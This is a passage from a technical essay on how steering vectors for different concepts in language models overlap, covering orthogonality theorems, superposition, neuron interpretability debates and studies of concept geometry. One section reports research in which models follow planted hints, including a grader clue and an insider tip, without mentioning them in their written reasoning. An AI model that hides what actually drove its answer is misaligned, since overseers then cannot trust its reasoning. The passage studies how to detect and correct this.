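The theorems so far don't determine the angle between the steering vectors of two different concepts, and in the solvable network of the previous section we assumed it was 90 degrees. Jiang and colleagues prove that the vectors of unrelated concepts are orthogonal in their latent conditional model. Their proof requires that the model predicts well and that each concept's embedding vectors are parallel to its unembedding vectors. Real language models meet the second condition poorly.

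### From log-odds to a right angle

Take royalty and gender again, with the context (1, ?), which fixes royalty and leaves gender open. Jiang and colleagues call two concepts unrelated if the graph of dependencies separates them. Learning that a person is royal then doesn't change the odds that the person is female. A model with the right probabilities must therefore give "queen" over "king" the same log-odds after (1, ?) as after (?, ?), which fixes nothing. Writing $\Delta_{\text{royal}}$ for queen − king as before, and subtracting one log-odds from the other, we get

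$$\big(\lambda(1,?) - \lambda(?,?)\big)\cdot\Delta_{\text{royal}} = 0.$$

This is Theorem 7 for two concepts. In general, let $i$ be the concept being predicted and $j$ the one being learned. Let $c$ be a token, and $d$ a context that agrees with $c$ and leaves $i$ open. Then

$$\gamma(c_{i\to1}) - \gamma(c_{i\to0}) \;\perp\; \lambda(d_{j\to c_j}) - \lambda(d_{j\to ?}),$$

where $c_{i\to1}$ is the token $c$ with concept $i$ set to 1, and $d_{j\to ?}$ is the context $d$ with concept $j$ left open.

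The theorem relates an unembedding vector for gender to an embedding change for royalty. Corollary 8 uses this to relate two unembedding vectors. The same argument for commoners shows that $\lambda(0,?) - \lambda(?,?)$ is orthogonal to $\Delta_{\text{common}}$, or woman − man. If both gender vectors point along one direction $u$, then $u$ is orthogonal to both embedding changes, and so to their difference, $\lambda(1,?) - \lambda(0,?)$, which is the embedding vector for royalty. If this vector is parallel to royalty's unembedding vector, king − man, then $u$ is also orthogonal to king − man.

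The equation in Theorem 7 can hold even when the concepts are dependent, but dependence causes a problem for the corollary. Suppose 30% of people are kings, 10% queens, 20% common men and 40% common women, so that gender depends heavily on royalty. The odds of "queen" against "king" are 1 to 3 whether or not we know that the person is royal, because knowing this rules out only the other two words. The equation therefore holds. But after (?, ?), the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −1.10 and those of "woman" over "man" are +0.69. In the model, these log-odds are the inner products of the two gender vectors with the same embedding. Vectors that point the same way can't give inner products of opposite sign, so a model that gets these odds right can't have exactly parallel gender vectors.

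The corollary also depends on the coordinates, while Theorem 7 does not. In the earlier four-word example, the change by $A$ left gender's unembedding vector, (1, 0), orthogonal to language's embedding vector, (0, 1). But the cosine between the two concepts' unembedding vectors rose to 0.71, because language's unembedding vector, (1, 1), no longer matched its embedding vector. Correct predictions alone therefore can't make the unembedding vectors orthogonal; something must also make the embedding and unembedding vectors match, such as the gradient-descent effect in Theorem 5.

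If the cosine between royalty's embedding and unembedding vectors is $m$, the corollary's argument limits the cosine between the unembedding vectors for royalty and gender to at most $\sqrt{1-m^2}$. In the simulations, $m$ was about 0.98, which gives a limit of 0.20. For the Winograd pairs in LLaMA-2, $m$ averaged 0.042, which gives a limit of 0.999. So I don't think the corollary explains the near-orthogonality in LLaMA-2, which is in any case close to what you would get from random vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

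### Dependent concepts

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the vectors of different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the graph linked the concepts. The simulations used only a few dimensions, and two random directions in seven dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.38, so a value near zero is more informative in these simulations than in LLaMA-2. But the reported cosines are averages over ten runs, so positive and negative values may have partly cancelled.

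Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation for this, though not a theorem. Within a concept, inner products have to be large. Let $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_M$ again be the embeddings of the female and male contexts, and suppose every probability the model assigns is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Their Proposition 11 then implies

$$(\lambda_F - \lambda_M)\cdot\Delta_{\text{royal}} \;>\; \ln\frac{(p_F-\varepsilon)(p_M-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

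where $p_F$ is the true probability of "queen" in the female context and $p_M$ that of "king" in the male one. If both are 0.25, an error of 0.001 requires an inner product of at least 11, and an error of one in a million requires about 25. The bound grows without limit as the predictions improve, because the model is trying to represent a probability of zero.

The inner product between two concepts' vectors usually has to account only for a finite change in the odds. If 30% of commoners and 70% of royals are female, as at the extremes of the simulations, the log-odds of being female differ by 1.69 between the two groups. If the embedding and unembedding vectors match and all have a squared length of 11, an inner product of 1.69 gives a cosine of about 0.15. With a squared length of 25, the cosine is about 0.07. More training lengthens the vectors while the difference in the odds stays the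 same, so the cosine shrinks.

This argument fails if one concept practically determines the other. If no royals were female, for example, the inner product between "royal" and "female" would have to grow along with the others. The theory rules this out by assuming that every combination of concepts has a positive probability.

### Too few kinds of context

Theorem 7 also assumes that training includes every kind of context. Jiang and colleagues use an example with three concepts and eight tokens, 000 to 111, to show what can happen when it doesn't. If the model learns only the conditional probabilities for the first concept, the tokens form two clusters by its value. If the model learns the conditional probabilities for the first two concepts, the tokens form four clusters. The second concept's vector then doesn't depend on the third concept's value, so 110 − 100 is parallel to 111 − 101.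 But neither is parallel to 010 − 000, the same change among tokens whose first concept is 0, so the directions of the first two concepts are *coupled*.

The averaged steering vectors for two concepts can be orthogonal even when the vectors between individual clusters are not. Suppose four clusters sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, with one digit for each concept. The edges 10→11 and 00→01 both change the second concept, but they are at right angles. The edge 10→11 has a cosine of 0.5 with 01→11 and −0.5 with 00→10, both of which change the first concept. These cosines cancel when we average over the pairs, so the averaged vectors for the two concepts are orthogonal. A researcher who compares only those averages would miss the coupling between the concepts.

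Missing contexts can also make two concepts fully parallel. Suppose the only contexts with information about royalty or gender describe either a royal woman, where the right word is "queen", or a man who isn't royal, where the right word is "man". "King" and "woman" are wrong in both, so if they start with the same scores, gradient descent gives their unembeddings the same updates, and woman − king stays at its starting value. Meanwhile, the gender vector queen − king and the royalty vector queen − woman grow without limit. Because these two vectors differ only by woman − king, their cosine tends to 1.

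This happens even with unlimited dimensions. A new kind of context separates the two concepts. After (1, ?), "king" is possible and "woman" is not, so training has to push the two words apart. If the embedding of the new context is orthogonal to that of the royal-woman context and both have had an equally strong effect, the cosine between the two concepts' vectors falls from 1 to 0.71.

A model can avoid coupling concepts without training on every possible context. Ten concepts give 1,024 patterns of hidden and visible concepts, and Jiang and colleagues found that training on at most 50 of them still gave an average within-concept cosine of 0.974 among the unembeddings. But they chose the patterns at random, and the chance that two given concepts are both hidden or both visible in each of 50 random patterns is negligible. In real text, some pairs of concepts almost always occur together,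 so the number of contexts is probably a poor predictor of whether a model can tell two concepts apart.

### The overlap that limited room forces

A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of the concept vectors must overlap, and we can calculate by how much.

Put the inner products of $N$ unit vectors into an $N\times N$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $N$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because the vectors span at most $d$ dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues equal $N/d$ and is then $N^2/d$. Removing the diagonal and averaging over the remaining $N(N-1)$ entries gives

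$$\text{average of }\cos^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}.$$

This is the Welch bound. The table gives its square root, which is the smallest possible root-mean-square cosine, alongside $1/\sqrt d$, the value for random directions.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Smallest possible | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
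| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

In a small network, the shortage of dimensions forces concept vectors to overlap heavily, but in a model the size of LLaMA-2, even a million concept vectors need not overlap more than random vectors do. The bound applies to the average overlap, so individual pairs can have much larger cosines. However, a shortage of dimensions would not explain a cosine of 0.3 between two concepts in such a model.

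The number of directions that fit also rises very quickly as the allowed cosine similarity between them increases. By a standard bound on random directions, a 4,096-dimensional space can hold at least 28,000 vectors if no two have a cosine similarity above 0.1, and at least 10 billion if the limit is 0.15.

### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that use this room. They call a concept a *feature*. Each feature has a strength, which is zero when the feature is absent, and it adds its vector multiplied by that strength to the activation. The steering vector from "absent" to "present" is therefore the feature's own vector. A network is in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions.

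Their network compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $Wx$ and tries to reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's vector. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features in two dimensions, when all the features are usually present, the network represents the two most important ones at a right angle and drops the other three. As the features become sparser, it represents more of them, at first as *antipodal pairs*, whose vectors are exact opposites, and then in other arrangements. Without the ReLU, the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

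The ReLU lets two features share a dimension with little error if their vectors are antipodal and they rarely occur together. Suppose their vectors are 1 and −1, and $b = 0$. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, the reconstruction before the ReLU is (0.8, −0.8), which the ReLU corrects to (0.8, 0). Errors occur only when both are present. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give (0.3, 0). If each feature is present independently 5% of the time, both are present in one input in 400. If they never occur together, sharing the dimension causes no error. If both vectors were 1, the two features would be indistinguishable.

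Small overlaps with many features also add up. If $k$ features with random directions are present at full strength in a $d$-dimensional space, measuring one of them by projecting onto its vector picks up noise from the others with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.10 for 40 features and 0.49 for 1,000. Sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once, therefore matters as much as the total number of features.

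### Correlated features

When dimensions are limited, the vectors of two concepts can become an antipodal pair, with a cosine of −1, which is as far from orthogonal as possible. Which concepts become antipodal depends on the data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because they rarely or never occur together from features that share them because the structure of the data makes sharing natural.

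For features that occur together, two recent papers seem to disagree. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between feature vectors in networks trained from different random seeds. When the features were uncorrelated, the angles varied widely from seed to seed. When features were correlated in pairs, the two members of each pair became orthogonal, but the angles between different pairs still varied. When all the features were correlated, the geometry was almost the same for every seed, with the features in a fixed order around a cycle. The paper's explanation is that this avoids interference, which would otherwise be frequent between features that are often present together.

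*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), however, found that the vectors of related words cluster together in autoencoders (networks that learn to reconstruct their input) trained on realistic data. Interference between these overlapping vectors can help the network reconstruct a word when related words are also present, because their vectors contribute to the right answer.

The number of available dimensions may explain why the two results differ. Consider a linear autoencoder and two features of equal variance with a correlation of 0.9. With two dimensions, it can store both features exactly, using orthogonal vectors. With one dimension, it preserves the most variance by giving them the same vector, which keeps $(1+0.9)/2$, or 95%. If the correlation were −0.9, it would give them opposite vectors and also preserve 95%. So correlated features can be orthogonal if there are enough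 dimensions for both, and parallel otherwise. The networks in these papers are not linear, so this calculation shows only that the findings are compatible.

The result for uncorrelated features is the most relevant to unrelated concepts. If there are too few dimensions, their vectors need not be orthogonal, and the angle between them may depend only on the random seed. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in their simulations, the vectors *within* each concept stayed fairly well aligned, but this does not make different concepts orthogonal. Seven concepts in four dimensions, for example, must have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.35 with each other.

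### Is the packing arbitrary?

Researchers came to believe in superposition partly because of *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped collect the evidence.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. In another example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata reports that nothing later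 in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

He blames most of what remains hard to interpret on poor tools and on an architecture whose late layers learned badly. When he retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car that a larger network would separate.

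Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on the threshold for "one thing". He mostly attributes multiple meanings to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

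The idea has an obvious weakness, because a broad enough description will fit almost any list. Dean Ball, defending the idea in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that their common feature is being made in Italy. That could be the neuron's real function, or a clever guess made after seeing the list. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, considered it solid but partly overstated. He noted that the 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7%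 of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project interpreted. That project studied GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times gives a fairer comparison by reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

Two papers in November tested the idea more systematically. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict when they would fire, using random directions as a baseline. They conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one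 about a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

These results concern neurons, but steering vectors are usually in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions, and neurons with clear meanings make that more likely in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. Even if only a tenth of the neurons had distinct meanings, there would be about 19 meanings for every dimension, so those neurons' vectors could not all be orthogonal.

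If Cammarata's argument is right, it changes which concepts we should expect to overlap. Arbitrary packing would make unrelated concepts overlap if they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization would mostly make related ones overlap. A smaller network would merge more of these related concepts, as with the different kinds of car. Both accounts are compatible with a cosine close to zero for two truly unrelated concepts in a large model.

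## Which distinct concepts share a direction in trained models, and why?

A large model has room to keep unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal, but many of the concepts people want to steer are related. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.94. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) measured this while comparing 1,036 concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety.

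### A thousand concepts from stories

Each concept on their list has an explicit opposite, such as warmth and coldness. The researchers supplied a one- or two-sentence description of each pair, and two language models wrote the stories. For each story, the model first invented a setting and characters, then wrote two versions, one for each side of the pair. The stories span five languages and ten genres, with 1,000 per side and about two million in total, and cost roughly $500 to generate. The steering vector is the difference between the two sides' mean activations, averaged over every token of a story after the first 50. Because both versions share a setting and characters, many of the confounds that distort other steering vectors cancel.

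In layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the vectors closest to warmth by cosine similarity include empathy (0.943), emotional availability (0.887) and care (0.850). The cosines then fall gradually, with no gap separating near-synonyms from the other concepts. The median cosine between warmth and all 1,035 other concepts is 0.163, about ten times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

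That median partly reflects how the researchers ordered the pairs. Most of their examples put the desirable side first, as in warmth over coldness or care over harm. If half the pairs put the undesirable side first, many of the cosines would change sign and the median would probably be close to zero.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether close neighbours could be noisy estimates of the same vector. They split each concept's stories in half and computed a vector from each half. The two vectors typically had a cosine of about 0.995. After correcting for the smaller samples, a vector from 1,000 new stories would typically be about 4 degrees from the original, whereas warmth and empathy are 19 degrees apart. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the noise.

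Models from different companies show nearly the same pattern of similarities between concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues computed the cosines between each concept and the 1,035 others in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then compared each concept's list of cosines between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. For example, 29 concepts related to cooperation and compromise have an average pairwise cosine of 0.76, 0.71 and 0.74 in the three models, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

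All three models' vectors were computed from the same stories, however, so some of this agreement may come from the texts. If stories about warmth and stories about empathy use the same words, any reasonable model will give them similar vectors. Word frequencies alone can distinguish the two sides of most pairs. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore took ten concepts and replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, and the lowest, for "utilitarian push", was 0.78. The vectors don't depend on a handful of keywords, but the rest of the wording still differs between the two sides. Computing all the between-concept cosines from word counts would show how much of the pattern word counts alone can reproduce.

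### A few directions behind much of the overlap

Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how many directions the whole set of vectors effectively uses. For $N$ vectors of length 1, their measure is equal to

$$\frac{N^2}{\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(v_i,v_j)}.$$

The participation ratio, which measures the effective number of directions the concept vectors span, would be 1,036 if all the vectors were orthogonal and 1 if they were all parallel. In layer 25 of Qwen3-8B it is 10.3, which implies a root-mean-square cosine of 0.31 between different concepts, about twenty times the chance level. Capturing 90% of the vectors' total squared length still takes 46 directions.

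The leading direction accounts for 24% and separates good from bad. In Llama 3.1 8B, its cosine is 0.90 with earning trust (as opposed to breaking it) and 0.87 with collaboration (as opposed to sabotage). The trust vector is therefore 26 degrees from the good–bad direction and the collaboration vector is 30 degrees from it, so the two vectors are at most 56 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.57. Trust and collaboration would have a substantial cosine even if the good–bad direction were all they had in common.

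Product reviews provide an outside check on this interpretation. The average of all the concept vectors, which closely follows the leading direction, has a cosine of about 0.3 with the difference between the mean activations of five-star and one-star Amazon reviews. That is well above chance but far from parallel, so the direction probably includes more than the sentiment of a review. The leading direction also depends on which concepts the researchers chose. A list of mostly moral and social concepts will have a strong good–bad direction, but a list of colours, chemical elements and verb tenses might not.

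Personality vectors have a similar structure. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character to get the role's vector. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance.

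In all three models, the leading direction has roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. When a model plays no role, its activations lie close to the first end. Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation when the model plays no role minus the average when it fully plays one. In the middle layer of each model, the cosine between this axis and the leading direction is above 0.71. Steering slightly away from the Assistant end makes the models more likely to take on another identity. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the leading direction ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

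A bard and a ghost have little in common as characters, but their vectors share a component because both differ from an AI assistant. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may not be the cause, since Lu and colleagues found nearly identical directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which hadn't had this training. The base model was reading answers that the assistant version had written, so the text already contained the contrast between the assistant and other characters. The result still shows that a base model represents this contrast strongly when it reads such text. Only the differences between personas are low-dimensional, as these directions explain just 19–34% of the variance in the models' activations on ordinary chats.

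### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Warmth and empathy also overlap for people, so a shared direction is unsurprising. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied three concepts that people keep apart: whether an action is morally good, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an object is expensive.

They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer drugs. Each sentence had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so grammar and morality varied independently across the 68 sentences. Another 68 sentences combined the same actions with an irrelevant object in the background, such as a watch costing $25 or $7,500. Human ratings of morality had a correlation of 0.05 with human ratings of grammaticality, and the same correlation with the objects' prices.

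Many models did not separate moral, grammatical and economic value. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave an average score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. A sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages scored 9.29. The table shows correlations between the models' ratings and the human moral ratings, and between their economic ratings and the logarithm of the real price.

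| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Economic ratings and morality | Economic ratings and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Qwen3 32B and the closed models from OpenAI and Google rated grammar almost independently of morality, and Cho and colleagues did not find entangled behaviour in the large closed models. The two kinds of entanglement can occur separately, since Gemma 3 27B has one and GPT-5.4 nano has the other. The economic ratings are harder to interpret because the models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and someone could reasonably think a donated kidney is worth more than the watch beside it.

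Inside the open models, Cho and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each kind of value from separate examples, such as 48 good actions and 48 bad ones for morality. They then projected the activations of the test sentences onto these vectors and correlated the projections. If $u$ and $v$ are two of the vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sentences' activations, this correlation is

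$$r = \frac{u^\top\Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma\, v}}.$$

The correlation between activations along two vectors equals the vectors' cosine only if the activations vary equally in all directions. Two orthogonal vectors can have a correlation of 0.75 if the activations along them vary together, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.94 for warmth and empathy.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical projections peaked at 0.75, in layer 21. The grammatical projection depended on both the grammar and the morality of the sentence, whereas the moral projection depended only on morality. The models' ratings had the same asymmetry. A difference in effect size would be enough to cause this, so it doesn't establish that morality dominates the other kinds of value. Suppose moral content moves the activation by 5 units along one direction, grammar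 moves it by 1 unit along another, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.3. The projection onto the moral direction then changes by 5 for morality and 0.3 for grammar, while the projection onto the grammatical direction changes by 1 for grammar and 1.5 for morality. The actions in these sentences are extreme, so their moral content may have the larger effect.

The economic results are less consistent across layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and economic projections was 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B had a similar reversal. A single direction for "good" throughout the network would not produce this pattern.

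Cho and colleagues tested whether the overlap affects behaviour by reversing the morality component of the model's activations while it rated grammar or price. They replaced each activation $h$ at one layer with $h - 2(h\cdot\hat u)\hat u$, where $\hat u$ is the morality vector scaled to length 1. Removing the component instead of reversing it had no reliable effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the reversal reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. In the middle layers it also made the grammar ratings more accurate, and at the best layer it raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

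This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other judgements, but reversing a component is a strange way to remove interference. If a grammar rating were $g + 0.5m$, where $g$ is grammar and $m$ is morality, and all of the moral influence passed through this one vector, the reversal would give $g - 0.5m$, which is no more accurate. Reversal helps if only part of the influence passes through the vector, and it removes the influence completely if that part is exactly half, because the reversed half cancels the rest. The experiment therefore can't show how much the moral and grammatical directions overlap.

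### Vectors for different cues

The apparent overlap between two vectors can also depend on how researchers choose the layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions that hinted at a wrong answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata, a clue about how the grader works or an improper insider tip. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The researchers computed a vector for each kind of hint by subtracting the average activation for answers that did not mention the hint from the average for those that did.

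In Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models, the vectors for the professor, metadata and insider-tip hints had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. The vector for the grader hint had slightly negative cosines with all three. The two smaller models showed no consistent alignment, and in Gemma 3 4B two of the vectors had a cosine of −0.84. Gemma 3 12B was also the only model in which steering reliably made the reasoning mention the hint, which might suggest that larger models develop a general direction for disclosing hints.

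But each vector came from the layer where a probe best predicted whether the answer would mention that hint, and these layers ranged from 3 to 41. When Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from template answers, all at one middle layer of each model, the average cosine between hints was 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma 3 12B. So the smaller models do have a shared direction under these conditions. Some of this similarity may come from the templates, which resemble each other in ways that real answers do not. The comparison doesn't support the idea that the shared direction appears only in larger models.

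### Why do the vectors overlap?

**Lack of room** is the easiest explanation to test, but most of the evidence is against it. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, enough for all 1,036 concept vectors to be exactly orthogonal. It must also store many other concepts, but even a million vectors need a root-mean-square cosine of only 0.016, far below the measured 0.31. Cho and colleagues found no relation between entanglement and parameter count or residual stream width. Room could still matter for closely related concepts such as warmth and empathy, since the smaller networks in Cammarata's experiments merged related concepts that larger ones kept separate.

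**Similar effects on the next token** would require similar vectors in the last layer. By the log-odds formula, two last-layer vectors that change all the log-odds by the same amounts must be identical if the differences between unembeddings span the space. In earlier layers, vectors with similar effects can be very different, as Wang and colleagues found with their codenames. Nguyen and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, and their cosines with the difference-of-means vectors for the same hint were at most 0.04 in absolute value. Yet in Gemma 3 12B, on the question set where steering worked best, both kinds of vector raised the rate of hint mentions in the reasoning by 24 to 28 percentage points.

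Indirect evidence from Scherbakov and colleagues also suggests that the pattern of similarities between concepts doesn't depend on promoting particular words. They multiplied middle-layer vectors by the unembeddings to see which tokens each vector promoted. For the same concept in two models, only about 3% of the tokens in the combined top-20 lists appeared in both, although the similarities between concepts matched almost perfectly across the two models. The test is crude because it skips the layers in between and because models split words into tokens differently.

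The remaining explanations are **overlap in meaning** and **co-occurrence in the training data**, which are hard to separate because related concepts usually occur in similar texts. The high cosines within families of concepts such as cooperation are consistent with both. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* finds that cosines between semantic directions follow the associations in people's survey answers, which is also consistent with both.

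"Co-occurrence" can also mean two things. Words may appear near each other, or they may appear in the same kinds of context without ever meeting. Older word-embedding methods relied on the second kind of similarity, which is why they often placed "hot" close to "cold". A steering vector is a difference, so whatever "warm" and "cold" share cancels, and what matters is how the choice between them varies from context to context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, in which training factors a table of contexts and next tokens, makes this concrete. Suppose the table gives these changes in log-odds:

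| Context | "warm" over "cold" | "empathetic" over "indifferent" |
|---|---|---|
| A hug | 2 | 2 |
| Soup | 2 | 0 |
| Listening to a friend | 1 | 2 |

The cosine between the two columns is 0.71, and it rises to 0.95 without the soup. The model's vectors would not have exactly these cosines, because the model divides the table between its embeddings and unembeddings, but they would follow the same pattern. This suggests one reason why warmth and empathy are so close in the story study. Stories about how people treat each other leave out most of the contexts in which warmth has nothing to do with empathy.

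Co-occurrence alone doesn't force two concepts' vectors to align if the model has room to separate them. But a language model might benefit from overlap between the vectors of concepts that make the same continuations likely, much as the autoencoders in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* benefited from overlap between the vectors of related words.

Morality and grammar are the most informative case, since they have little in common in meaning and people rate them independently. Cho and colleagues suspect that the word "good" is responsible. English uses it for deeds, sentences and bargains alike, so representing all three similarly would help a model predict evaluative words. Consistent with this, the correlations between projections were already present in base models. A simpler version of the co-occurrence account is that immoral actions and ungrammatical sentences are both rare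 in text, and the models respond to rarity. Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B using sentences that were equally probable under the model at each level of grammaticality, and the correlation between its moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40.

On balance, patterns of word use explain more of the evidence than shared meaning does. They can account for the overlap between warmth and empathy and the overlap between morality and grammar. Perhaps they also explain why the vectors for correct code and working programs fall into the same family as conscientiousness and reliability. Nobody has confirmed this by changing the training data. One could train two small models on the same text, except with "good" replaced in one model's copy by a different word for each kind of value, and see whether the overlap shrinks. The reversal between layers in the economic results would still need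 a separate explanation.

### When do two labels name one concept?

Warmth and empathy passed the split-half test, but that test covers only the noise from sampling stories. A vector also changes with the kind of text used. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors for the same concept across languages, genres and writing models, and Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors for the professor hint across sets of questions.

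| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same concept, one language against the other four | 0.95–0.96 |
| Same concept, one genre against the other nine | 0.91–0.92 |
| Same concept, stories by one model against stories by the other | 0.87 |
| Same hint in Gemma 3 12B, GPQA questions against MMLU questions | 0.78 |
| Same hint in Gemma 3 12B, GPQA questions against BBH questions | 0.15 |
| Warmth against empathy, same writing models | 0.94 |

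The first three rows are medians over all concepts, and the low value for BBH may come from its very early layer. Even so, changing the author of the stories typically turns a concept's vector by 30 degrees, more than the 19 degrees between warmth and empathy. No cosine threshold could therefore separate "same concept" from "different concepts" in this table. A fairer comparison would check whether the warmth vector from one author's stories is closer to the warmth vector or the empathy vector from the other author's stories.

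Truth is a harder case because the same label can give orthogonal vectors. Take true and false statements of the form "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The difference between their averages contains whatever the model uses to represent truth, $t$, but also anything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as whether the city and the country belong together. Call this second component $p$. In negated statements, the true one is "Paris is not in Japan", so $p$ has the opposite sign. The two datasets give

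$$v_{\text{affirmative}} = t + p, \qquad v_{\text{negated}} = t - p.$$

If $t$ and $p$ are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between these "truth" vectors is 0. Here $p$ is the interaction component of truth and negation, in the terms of the section on how alignment develops. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes this kind of structure in several language models, with one direction for truth in general and another whose sign depends on negation.

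Each dataset mixes truth with something else, and averaging the two vectors recovers $t$, so the cosine of 0 doesn't show that the model has two unrelated concepts of truth. A high cosine can also mislead. If a researcher used only affirmative statements about cities and about animals, both vectors could contain $t$ and $p$, and their high cosine would look like proof of a universal truth direction.

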